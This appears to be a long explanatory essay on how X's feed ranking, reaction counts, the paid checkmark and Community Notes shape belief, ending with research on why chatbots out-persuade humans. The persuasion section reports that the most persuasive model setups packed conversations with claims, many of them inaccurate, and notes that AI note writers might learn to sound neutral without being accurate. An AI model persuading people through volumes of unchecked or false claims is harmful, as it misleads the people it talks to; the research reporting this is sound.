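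Replies may well also be less thoughtful than the argument needs. Writing one takes longer than pressing a button, but people write replies to mock and insult as well as to discuss. Mick reports that X now labels posts that seem to fish for replies and says that predicted replies will not count for them, although the public code does not show that this is in force. According to the same thread, X has also built, but not switched on, a 70% cut for strangers' posts that get more than seven reposts per hundred likes. This would penalize posts for their mix of reactions, which is close to what Li and Gao want.

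### What the formula promotes

People react to things they dislike, and a system that learns from reactions will show them more of those things. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 X users about 19 values, from humility to hedonism, and compared the answers with the posts in each user's two feeds (described in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026). X was more likely to promote a post into a user's For You feed if the post conflicted with that user's values. Users also engaged more with posts they disagreed with, which explains how the ranking could produce this result without anyone at X wanting it.

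In an earlier audit, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's ranked feed with the posts the same people would have seen in chronological order, and asked them what they thought of the posts. The ranking favoured angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side, which readers said made them feel worse about that side. Readers did not prefer the political posts the ranking chose. Ranking posts by what readers said they wanted reduced the hostility, but may also have made the feed more of an echo chamber. Readers' stated preferences also don't show which posts are well supported, since a reader may well prefer a false post that pleases her.

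The algorithmic feed also shows posts from different kinds of account. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in each feed for several hundred American users in 2023. Posts by news organisations were 58% less common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and posts by political activists were 27% more common. Conservative posts were 20% more common and liberal posts 3% more common. Newspapers generally employ people to check stories before publication, so a reader who moves to the algorithmic feed sees fewer posts that have been checked in this way, although an activist can be right where a newspaper is wrong.

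### Repetition

The illusory truth effect is the tendency to believe repeated claims. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate how likely 60 plausible statements were to be true, in three sessions two weeks apart. Ratings of the statements that appeared in every session rose each time, whether the statements were true or false, while ratings of those that appeared only once did not. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

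In 2015, Lisa Fazio and colleagues showed that repetition made people rate false statements as truer even when the statements contradicted something they knew. One of the statements was that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. In 2018, Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand tested actual fake-news headlines, laid out as they had appeared on Facebook. They found that people who had seen a headline once rated it as more accurate later, even after a week and even when a warning said that fact-checkers disputed the story. Repetition did not have this effect on absurd claims, such as that the earth is a perfect square. The increases were small, and most participants still disbelieved most of the false headlines.

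Repetition, like the chatbot's agreement about magnesium, adds evidence only if the sources are independent. If Ada starts at even odds on the claim that building will close the high street for three years, nine independent posts, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise her odds to 19,683 to 1. If all nine authors took the claim from the same leaflet, the posts would raise her odds only to 3 to 1. Her feed looks the same in both cases because it doesn't show where the authors got the claim.

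X's software limits some kinds of repetition. In the August 2026 version, according to JOPR, the second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, and a later step penalises posts that are too similar to others in the feed. The first rule would not have affected Ada's nine posts, because they came from nine accounts. The second might have removed a few of them from any one visit, but the same claim could still return the next day in different words. Penalising repeat posts by one author can even make a feed look more like independent agreement, by replacing one person's repetitions with posts from other people who may have copied that person.

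### Reaction counts

A post usually shows how many people have liked and reposted it. A large number looks like the agreement of many people, but much of that agreement can come from people following earlier votes. In a 2013 study, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave a single false upvote to randomly chosen new comments on a news site where users vote on each other's comments. The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote these comments than untouched ones, and their final ratings were 25% higher on average. A false downvote had no such lasting effect because other readers corrected it.

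That experiment measured votes, not beliefs. Mihai Avram and colleagues studied misinformation more directly in 2020 with an online game that showed players real articles next to randomly generated engagement numbers. The higher the number, the more likely players were to like or share articles from low-credibility sources, and the less likely they were to fact-check them. Players may share things in a game that they would not share in real life. But they responded to the numbers even though these were random and contained no information about the articles.

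Real like counts contain information, but much of it is about the ranking. In the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues recorded, the median post had 933 likes in the algorithmic feed and 40 in the chronological feed. A reader who switches to the algorithmic feed will see large numbers on most posts, because the system selects posts that people react to and then shows them to more people, who add more reactions. If Ada takes 900 likes as a sign that the claim about the high street has stood up to scrutiny, she is judging it by the standard of a feed where such numbers were rarer.

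*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) models this loop and tests it with several hundred participants. People chose an article from a ranked list and could then "highlight" it, which represented liking or sharing. Each choice changed the list that later participants saw. Articles near the top got more clicks just because of their position, and people with extreme views highlighted more.

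In the version that rewarded engagement most, a click added one point to an article's popularity and a click with a highlight added 101. One reader who highlighted an article could therefore raise it more than a hundred who only clicked. That version also ranked articles separately for left, centre and right participants. Compared with a neutral ranking, it led participants to read more extreme articles and widened the gap between what the left and the right read. Extreme readers pushed the articles they liked to the top of the list, where more moderate readers then saw them. The experiment introduced engagement rewards and personalisation together, so only the simulations separate their effects. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured what people clicked on, but not whether they changed their minds.

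### Switching the algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues paid American X users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey. About three quarters had been on the algorithmic feed before the study and the rest on the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

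Switching it on moved people's opinions in a conservative direction. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
- 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

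An index of all the questions on policy and current events shifted by 0.12 standard deviations, a small but clear effect. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift. Party allegiance and affective polarisation (dislike of the other party's supporters) did not change detectably. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of the political measures.

Users who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially activists. Posts from those accounts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left the chronological setting. People who had already used the algorithm for years would have followed such accounts long before the experiment, and they kept following them when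 the researchers switched the algorithm off.

This may explain the well-known null results from experiments that Meta ran with academics during the 2020 US election. In one, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. The users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their polarisation and political attitudes did not change detectably. In another, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut what Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, also without a measurable effect on attitudes. Both experiments changed the feeds of people who had long used the algorithm, so they may not support the conclusion many readers drew, that feed algorithms have little political influence. On X, switching the algorithm off also had no detectable effect, and a clear effect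 appeared only among people who switched it on.

The comparison does not show what would have happened on Facebook, because no one has run the switching-on experiment there, and X in 2023 had different users, a different formula and a new owner. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues have also pointed out that Meta was using emergency measures against misinformation around the 2020 election, so the standard feed in the experiment differed somewhat from Facebook's usual one. People who had chosen X's chronological feed before the study were older and more often had a college degree, and they may differ from other users in other ways. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for traits of this kind and the results held, but they could not adjust for traits such as a strong wish for control, which might lead a person both to choose the chronological feed and to react differently to the other one.

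Reordering a feed can change how people who already use X's algorithm feel about the other party. In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published an experiment with 1,256 X users, run during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes, and moved them up or down the feed for ten days. People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. X's own algorithm had no such effect in the study by Gauthier and colleagues, perhaps because switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of those changes may cancel out. The extension targeted only one kind of post.

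X's algorithm could have this effect without anyone at X intending to make users more conservative. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, suggests that the change in opinion could be a by-product of promoting political posts that attract attention. These posts happened to be more conservative in that place and period. Elsewhere, the same algorithm might push opinion to the left.

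### Attitudes and accuracy

A change in someone's opinions does not show that the opinions became less accurate. Most of what Gauthier and colleagues measured cannot be right or wrong the way a figure can. Someone who starts to rank immigration above health care has changed her priorities, and someone who thinks less of Zelensky may have learned something true about him or something false. The experiment would have given the same result either way. The earlier opinions were not necessarily the accurate ones, since a feed had helped shape them too, along with newspapers, friends and other sources.

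The results bear on justification because the feed researchers assigned to participants changed their opinions, and that feed selected posts by predicted reactions, which need not favour true posts. Some users may have become more convinced without better grounds, but others may have met a good argument in the feed, checked it, and changed their minds for that reason. Gauthier and colleagues recorded changes in people's opinions and in which accounts they followed, which isn't enough to tell how an individual user arrived at her view.

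Some of the Meta experiments measured accuracy. Guess and colleagues tested political knowledge, and Nyhan and colleagues asked about belief in false claims. Neither found a significant difference. As with the results on attitudes, the participants had already used the algorithm for years, so these results don't show what happens to someone's factual beliefs when she first switches it on. Testing that would take the design Gauthier and colleagues used, with factual questions that have known answers and that some posts in the feed get right and others get wrong. For Ada, one such question would be how long the works will close the high street.

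## X's paid checkmark and Community Notes

Ada's feed does not show where nine strangers got their claim about the high street, so she may judge it by who they are. For more than thirteen years Twitter helped users do this by putting a blue badge with a white tick next to the names of accounts whose identity it had confirmed. Under Elon Musk the company began selling the badge, and in 2025 the European Commission fined it for deceiving users. Over the same period the company expanded Community Notes, which shows a user's correction under a post only if people who usually disagree find it helpful.

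### What the badge used to certify

Twitter began verifying accounts in 2009, after the baseball manager Tony La Russa sued it over a fake page in his name. The company concentrated on prominent people because impersonating them would confuse the most users, according to Jackson and Szóka (2026) in *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe's €120 million X Decision*. Twitter eventually required accounts to be active, notable and authentic to get a badge.

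The badge showed readers that an account in a senator's name belonged to the senator. It didn't show that the senator's posts were true, but knowing who wrote a post can help a reader judge whether it is true. If Ada trusts the council about road closures, she needs to know which account is the council's.

Twitter never made clear how it chose among applicants, and the badge became a status symbol. Conservatives complained about a privileged few who also got extra features, such as the ability to limit replies. Because holders had to be notable as well as authentic, a reader could easily take the badge for an endorsement.

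Two experiments from 2019 suggest that people seldom made that mistake. Tavish Vaidya and colleagues, and separately Stephanie Edgerly and Emily Vraga, showed participants tweets with and without the badge. Neither team found that the badge made a tweet more credible, and Vaidya and colleagues concluded that people could distinguish between whether an account was authentic and whether its claims were believable. But neither experiment was about impersonation, in which readers may believe a post because they accept the name on it.

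### Selling the badge

In November 2022 Twitter started selling the checkmark for about $8 a month without verifying buyers' identities. Within a day or so, someone bought one for an account posing as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free. The real company apologised for the confusion. Its shares fell more than 4% the next day, but other drug companies' shares fell too, so the tweet may not have been the cause. Twitter stopped sales within days and resumed them in December with a review of each applicant. Impersonation continued, and in May 2023 an account with a checkmark that looked like a Bloomberg news feed helped spread a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon.

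In April 2023 the company announced that it would remove badges granted under the old rules. According to Jackson and Szóka, it made exceptions for accounts followed by at least 2,500 paying subscribers. A badge could therefore mean either that the holder had paid or that enough paying users followed the account. X did not explain all this on a help page until July 2024.

Madelyne Xiao and colleagues surveyed 299 Americans for a 2023 paper and found that more than half misunderstood what Twitter required for a blue badge. They also compared which accounts had badges before and after Twitter changed its requirements. Accounts that promoted cryptocurrencies, posted conservative political content or spoke well of Musk were more likely than others to have gained a badge.

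To get the checkmark, a subscriber must now have a display name, a profile photo, a confirmed phone number and some activity in the past 30 days. The account must also show no signs of deception or spam. If a subscriber changes the name or photo, X removes the checkmark until it reviews the account again, which makes it harder to buy a checkmark as one person and then pose as another. But X says the checkmark "does not mean that the account has been ID verified". It offers identity checks separately.

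These conditions make a fake account slightly more expensive, but they won't stop a swindler who hopes to take thousands from each victim. X also makes subscribers' replies more prominent and gives the most expensive tier the largest boost. In *Renting credibility*, written for the European consumer organisation BEUC, Samyn and Rossetti (2026) object that X changed the badge's meaning but kept its appearance. BEUC (2026) adds that nearly all the accounts pushing dubious investments in the main feed have the badge. It gives no count, and because X makes subscribers more visible, users would notice many badged swindlers even if swindlers subscribed no more often than other people. BEUC also says that amplified reach and the badge's credibility cost $3 a month, but X says its cheapest tier includes some priority for replies and no badge.

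### The European Commission's decision

The Commission opened its investigation in December 2023 and fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025. This was its first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)* breaks the fine down into €45 million for the badge, €40 million for withholding data from researchers and €35 million for an inadequate archive of advertisements.

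The European Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) summarizes the argument about the badge. Anyone can pay for "verified" status, and X does not meaningfully check who is behind the account. This makes it hard for users to judge whether accounts are authentic and exposes them to impersonation and other scams. The DSA does not require platforms to verify users, but it forbids them from falsely claiming to have done so.

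Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, explains the Commission's reasoning in more detail. Platforms had commonly confirmed a user's identity before giving an account a badge. X stopped doing this but kept the badge's design and the word "verified", and so benefited from the trust that the older practice had earned. X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing an application. Users had to go through three clicks, a pop-up window and a separate help page to learn what the badge now meant. The Commission also counted the paid boost for replies against X, because it showed badged accounts to more people.

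Article 25 of the DSA forbids platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users. It does not mention intention, so the Commission did not need to prove that anyone at X wanted to mislead people. Some philosophical accounts of manipulation would have required such proof.

Before the decision, X had tried to answer the complaint with a disclosure, quoted by Verdict, that described badge holders as "active, secure, and non-deceptive" subscribers, whether or not they were notable. According to Bitdefender, X appealed to the EU's General Court in February 2026, after the fine, alleging "an incomplete and superficial investigation" and serious procedural errors. The plaintiffs include Musk.

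Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee called the decision a pretext for censorship. They mocked one of its examples, a badged account named after Donald Duck, because hardly anyone would think the character was real. Jackson and Szóka reply that the Commission probably chose a cartoon character to avoid politics, and that the finding does not concern what users post. They think X could have avoided the charge in the United States, and probably in the EU, by clearly telling every user that the badge had changed.

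X's better defence may be that users have learned that the badge is for sale. The Commission's case depends on people still reading the badge as they did before X began selling it, and by December 2025 X had been selling it for three years. The survey by Xiao and colleagues supports the Commission, but it dates from soon after sales began. Even so, the badge gives little information to users who know it is for sale and may lead others to trust an impostor.

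X submitted proposals for changing the badge in March 2026. In the European Economic Area it now calls badge holders "Premium" instead of "verified", a change it describes on its help page as "business as usual". The new label no longer falsely calls them verified, but someone scrolling through a feed sees the same blue tick as before. The plan that the Commission accepted in July 2026 concerns advertisements and researchers' access to data, and the announcement does not mention the badge.

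The appeal was still pending in late September 2026, when the US Justice Department applied to support X. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the department accused the Commission of reaching beyond its jurisdiction to regulate American companies. A Commission spokesperson answered that the Commission had plenty of evidence and would defend the fine in court.

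### How Community Notes scores a note

Twitter launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, usually with a link to a source. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which X counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. A simple average would let the larger political camp decide which notes count as helpful. Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand found in 2022 that Birdwatch users were more likely to call a tweet misleading, and a note unhelpful, if its author was on the other political side.

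The system therefore tries to separate a note's quality from its appeal to one side. It predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall mean. The rater term i_u is high for people who find most notes helpful. The numbers f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product raises the prediction when they have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. The note's own term, i_n, is the approval that the other terms don't account for.

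The model uses only the ratings, with no labels for who is on the left or the right. It finds the values that best reproduce those ratings, so two people who keep rating notes alike end up with similar viewpoints. It also penalises large values, and the penalty weight is five times as high for i_u and i_n as for the viewpoints (0.15 against 0.03), so the model explains ratings by viewpoint wherever it can. In the 2025 code, the standard threshold for showing a note was an i_n of 0.40.

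Suppose two volunteers write notes on a post claiming that the tram will close Ada's high street for three years. One writes Note A, telling readers to ignore scaremongers who hate public transport. The other writes Note B, linking to the council's schedule, which gives eight months. A hundred people rate both notes. Eighty support the tram and have a viewpoint of +1, and twenty oppose it and have a viewpoint of −1. For simplicity, suppose also that the general mean is 0.3, the rater terms are zero and there is no penalty.

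| | Supporters' average rating | Opponents' average rating | Average of all 100 | Note's viewpoint f_n | Note's own term i_n | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.20 | No |
| Note B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |

The two notes have the same average rating. For note A, the only values that fit both camps are 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.0 for supporters and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for opponents. Its own term is 0.20, which is too low for X to show it, and ratings from another thousand supporters would not change that. Everyone rates note B 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so its own term is 0.5 and X shows it.

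The real system has more steps. A note needs at least five ratings, and the penalty holds back notes that have only a few. After a first round of scoring, the system drops raters whose past ratings often differed from the eventual result, then scores the notes again. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can rerun the calculation, but they cannot do this for the feed without the trained models.

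### Accuracy, speed and reach

The Community Notes that X shows seem to be mostly accurate, at least on medical questions. In 2024 Matthew Allen, John Ayers and colleagues checked a sample of 205 notes shown on posts about Covid-19 vaccines and found about 97% of them entirely accurate. Notes about vaccines can cite a large body of research, which makes them easier to check than notes about what a politician meant.

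Notes also slow a post's spread once they appear. Isaac Slaughter, Johan Ugander, Martin Saveski and colleagues (2025) compared posts that received a visible note with similar posts that did not. After a note appeared, reposts fell by about 46% and likes by about 44%. Over a post's whole life, reposts fell by only about 12%, because most sharing had happened before the note appeared.

Jürgen Pfeffer and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a tweet receives half its views within about 80 minutes. People need longer than that to write a note and collect ratings from both camps. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that the average time before a note appeared had fallen from more than 100 days in 2022 to 14 days. A few very late notes can raise that average a lot, but even a note that takes half a day misses most of a post's readers. This delay may be why Yuwei Chuai and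 colleagues detected no fall in overall engagement with misleading posts when they studied the system's public launch.

The same institute counted about 1.7 million notes up to March 2025, more than 90% of which had not reached the public. Some were poor, redundant or attached to posts that needed no correction, but accurate notes also went unshown. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online misinformation, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election for which volunteers had written accurate notes. For 74% of these posts, X had not shown a note to all users. The centre chose the posts itself, so the figure may not hold for misleading posts in general. It is consistent with how the model works, since raters agree least during an election.

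### Notes written by AI

NBC News reported that volunteers' submissions to Community Notes fell by about half between January and May 2025. In July 2025 X began a pilot that lets developers connect AI note writers. These programs can propose notes but cannot rate them, so their notes need approval from the same human raters as any others. X labels these notes as AI-written. In early 2026 X also began testing a process in which an AI system drafts a note and contributors suggest improvements.

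A program can draft a note within minutes of a post and cover subjects that volunteers don't get to. This shortens the delay, but rating the notes still takes time. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), Haiwen Li, Soham De and colleagues, some of them on X's Community Notes team, make the case for AI writers and list the dangers. Too many drafts could exhaust the volunteers who rate them. The researchers propose training the AI writers on raters' verdicts, but a model trained this way might learn to sound neutral and well sourced to both camps without becoming more accurate. Human writers can learn this too, but they get less practice because they write far fewer notes.

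### Agreement between camps and truth

The model measures whether people with different viewpoints find a note helpful. It has no term for truth, and those people may agree on something false or disagree about something true. Critics object that a fact one camp refuses to accept will never get a note, however good the evidence.

Approval from the other side is better evidence than approval from one's own. Suppose supporters of the tram approve 90% of the true notes that favour their side and 60% of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Opponents approve 50% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones, a ratio of 5. If the camps judge independently, 45% of the true notes and 6% of the false ones win approval from both, a combined ratio of 7.5. A reader who starts at even odds should then be 88% confident in a note that both approve, compared with 60% if the reader knew only that supporters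 had approved it.

With the same invented figures, 55% of the true notes never appear, which supports the critics' complaint. The reply fails if opponents approve a false note as readily as a true one, as they may when the note repeats something both camps believe. The opponents' ratio then drops to 1, and the combined ratio falls back to 1.5. This would happen if the raters all relied on the same mistaken newspaper report, even if they agreed about nothing else.

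Community Notes can flag one side more often than the other even though it requires agreement between raters from both camps. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand (2025) found that it flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. Raters must have accepted many notes that embarrassed their own camp, which would be hard to explain if they rated only out of loyalty.

Readers can also misjudge posts that have no note. In experiments with news headlines in 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate. On X, a post may lack a note because it is true, because nobody wrote one, because the ratings are still coming in or because raters from different camps disagreed about a proposed note. If Ada sees no note under the posts about her high street, she learns very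 little about how long it will close.

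## Why chatbots out-persuade people

Ben could ask the tram campaign's chatbot about his own street and get a specific answer, which Ada can't get from the posts in her feed. In experiments, language models now change people's minds in such conversations more than skilled human persuaders do. They seem to do this mainly by making more factual claims than a person has time to type, and readers are bad at telling which claims are false.

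This lead is new. In 2023, a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang found AI systems no more persuasive than people on average. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a later meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 that also found the two about equal. Results varied widely from study to study, mostly because of differences in the model, the topic, and whether the model held a conversation or wrote a single message. The average is therefore a poor guide to what a strong model can do in a live conversation.

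### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues to find out which features of a model matter for persuasion. More than 42,000 people in the UK took part, according to *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026). The preprint reported 76,977 participants, but *Science*, which published the study, corrected the description of the sample in February 2026.

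Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, explained the rating in writing, chatted with a model instructed to argue for a set position, and then rated the statement again. A model's effect is the difference between the final ratings of the people who chatted with it and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two turns and still get paid, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.

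GPT-4o moved people's opinions 41% further in conversation than with a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 moved them 52% further. The study also varied the models and their instructions.

| Change | Extra persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted effect on opinion (open models) | 2.3 |
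| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

To isolate the effect of size, the researchers trained open models of very different sizes for conversation in the same way, and the larger models persuaded more. Among models that companies had trained further by their own methods, size made no reliable difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 or Grok-3 did, though both are probably much larger. The older version of GPT-4o, probably the same size, moved them by 8.6. OpenAI had changed the post-training, the stages of training after a model learns to predict text, and that change added more to the model's persuasiveness than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

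Post-training aimed at changing beliefs also worked, at least on open models. It raised a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A group without much money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot and use it without a large company's permission.

Personalisation had little effect, although it has worried people since Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data to target voters. The researchers gave some models the participant's first rating and written explanation, and trained others on details such as age, ideology and party. None of these methods increased persuasion by more than one point. But any model can respond to what a person tells it during a conversation, so the experiment measures only the added effect of giving the model more information in advance.

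The instructions were written to test several theories about how people change their minds. One told the model to tell stories, another to appeal to the participant's moral values, and another to draw out the participant's views before arguing, a method known as deep canvassing. The instruction to give facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare request to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing and moral appeals did worse than the bare request.

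### Counting and checking claims

Because the factual instruction succeeded, Hackenburg and colleagues went on to measure information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. Ben's chatbot would make two such claims if it told him that the tram would cut his journey by ten minutes and bring 400 jobs, but none if it told him that the tram would make the town proud.

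The researchers used GPT-4o to identify claims in more than 91,000 conversations, and it found 466,769. To check the method, two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 messages. Their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Chatbots were more persuasive under instructions that led them to make more claims. The correlation was 0.76, and each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across every combination of model, training and instruction, the number of claims per conversation accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion. Among models post-trained by their developers, it accounted for 75%.

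These figures don't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, but an instruction to use facts may change a reply's tone and structure as well as the number of claims in it. The correlation is also very uncertain because it is based on only eight instructions, and its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99.

The researchers then had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100, and counted anything above 50 as accurate. 81% of the claims met this fairly generous standard. But the most effective ways of making models more persuasive also made them less accurate. With the factual instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The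 newer GPT-4o was also much more persuasive than the older one, but about 13 percentage points less accurate.

The most persuasive combinations the researchers could identify moved opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. In those conversations the models made an average of 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, across all conditions. People talking to the most persuasive chatbots therefore heard about three times as many true claims as average, but seven times as many false ones.

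The false claims do not seem to have been persuasive because they were false. Once the researchers took the total number of claims into account, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. They also told one large model to use made-up information, and it did not become more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. A model pushed to keep making factual claims may run short of accurate ones and add inaccurate ones.

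### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

If persuasion depends on the number of claims, a machine that writes 300 words in a second should out-persuade any human. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using 18,978 conversations held between October 2025 and May 2026. They used six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the experiments on political attitudes, they instructed all the models to rely on information. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

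The researchers sought out skilled human opponents. They recruited 87 of the best competitors from a tournament among 1,154 online workers. They also hired 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000 plus a bonus for each conversation. A later experiment used 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

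| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9 points, for one of the coached debaters, which is 4 points below the AI's average. Of the participants who opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

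For the coaching, 43 debaters returned and spent eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions, see how far each earlier conversation had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, which could easily be chance.

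The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. Over a typical conversation, the AI wrote about 1,900 words, while even a coached debater wrote fewer than 300. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' original length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The slower, shorter AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, with both ratings falling by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well the AI understood them fell by only about half as much. These results fit the idea that the AI's advantage came from information. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant difference between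 AI and human persuaders.

But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a rise of 54%, so they must have been making four or five by the end. The restricted AI made about 12 and only tied with them, so the debaters' claims were more persuasive on average. They may have picked better facts or used each one more effectively. The restriction also changed length and speed together, so the experiment doesn't show whether length or speed mattered more.

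A fourth experiment tested whether the AI could persuade people to donate money. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, to raise money for the same charity. After a conversation of about ten minutes, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

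Giving up a few pence of a bonus just received is a much smaller sacrifice than a monthly donation. The AI also used a different strategy from the one in the political experiments, giving concrete facts about what a donation would achieve. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that information-heavy conversations are less effective at getting people to act politically than at changing their opinions. The AI's success at fundraising therefore doesn't show that making more claims gets people to donate.

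### Whether people respond to reasons

People might find 37 claims more convincing than 12 for several reasons. Each claim might add a little weight. A longer list might be more likely to include the one fact that matters to a particular listener. Or the listener might assume, without weighing the facts, that a position with so many claims behind it must be right. Hackenburg and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between these possibilities with their data.

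In the last case, the listener would be using the number of claims to judge whether a position is true, and that number is a poor criterion. The researchers told each model which position to take. If a model can find as many claims for one side as for the other, the number of claims has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives the listener no reason to prefer the side she hears.

Participants responded to false claims as well as true ones. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had "lied or made things up", and false claims were as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned something as true ones were. Participants may still have been reasoning. Someone who hears that a policy saved a city £20 million, and concludes that it is worth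 trying, has responded to a reason even if the figure is invented. But she could not check the figure in the time she had, because 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation means a new one about every 23 seconds. Rational persuasion requires that people can inspect the reasons they hear, and at that speed they can inspect very few.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, by Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), describes a more direct test, in which the researchers changed the reasons but kept the recommendation the same. In one of the everyday dilemmas they used, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants rated what the seller should do from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the generous one), then asked a chatbot called AdviceAI questions of their own. They then read its advice on the dilemma and answered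 again.

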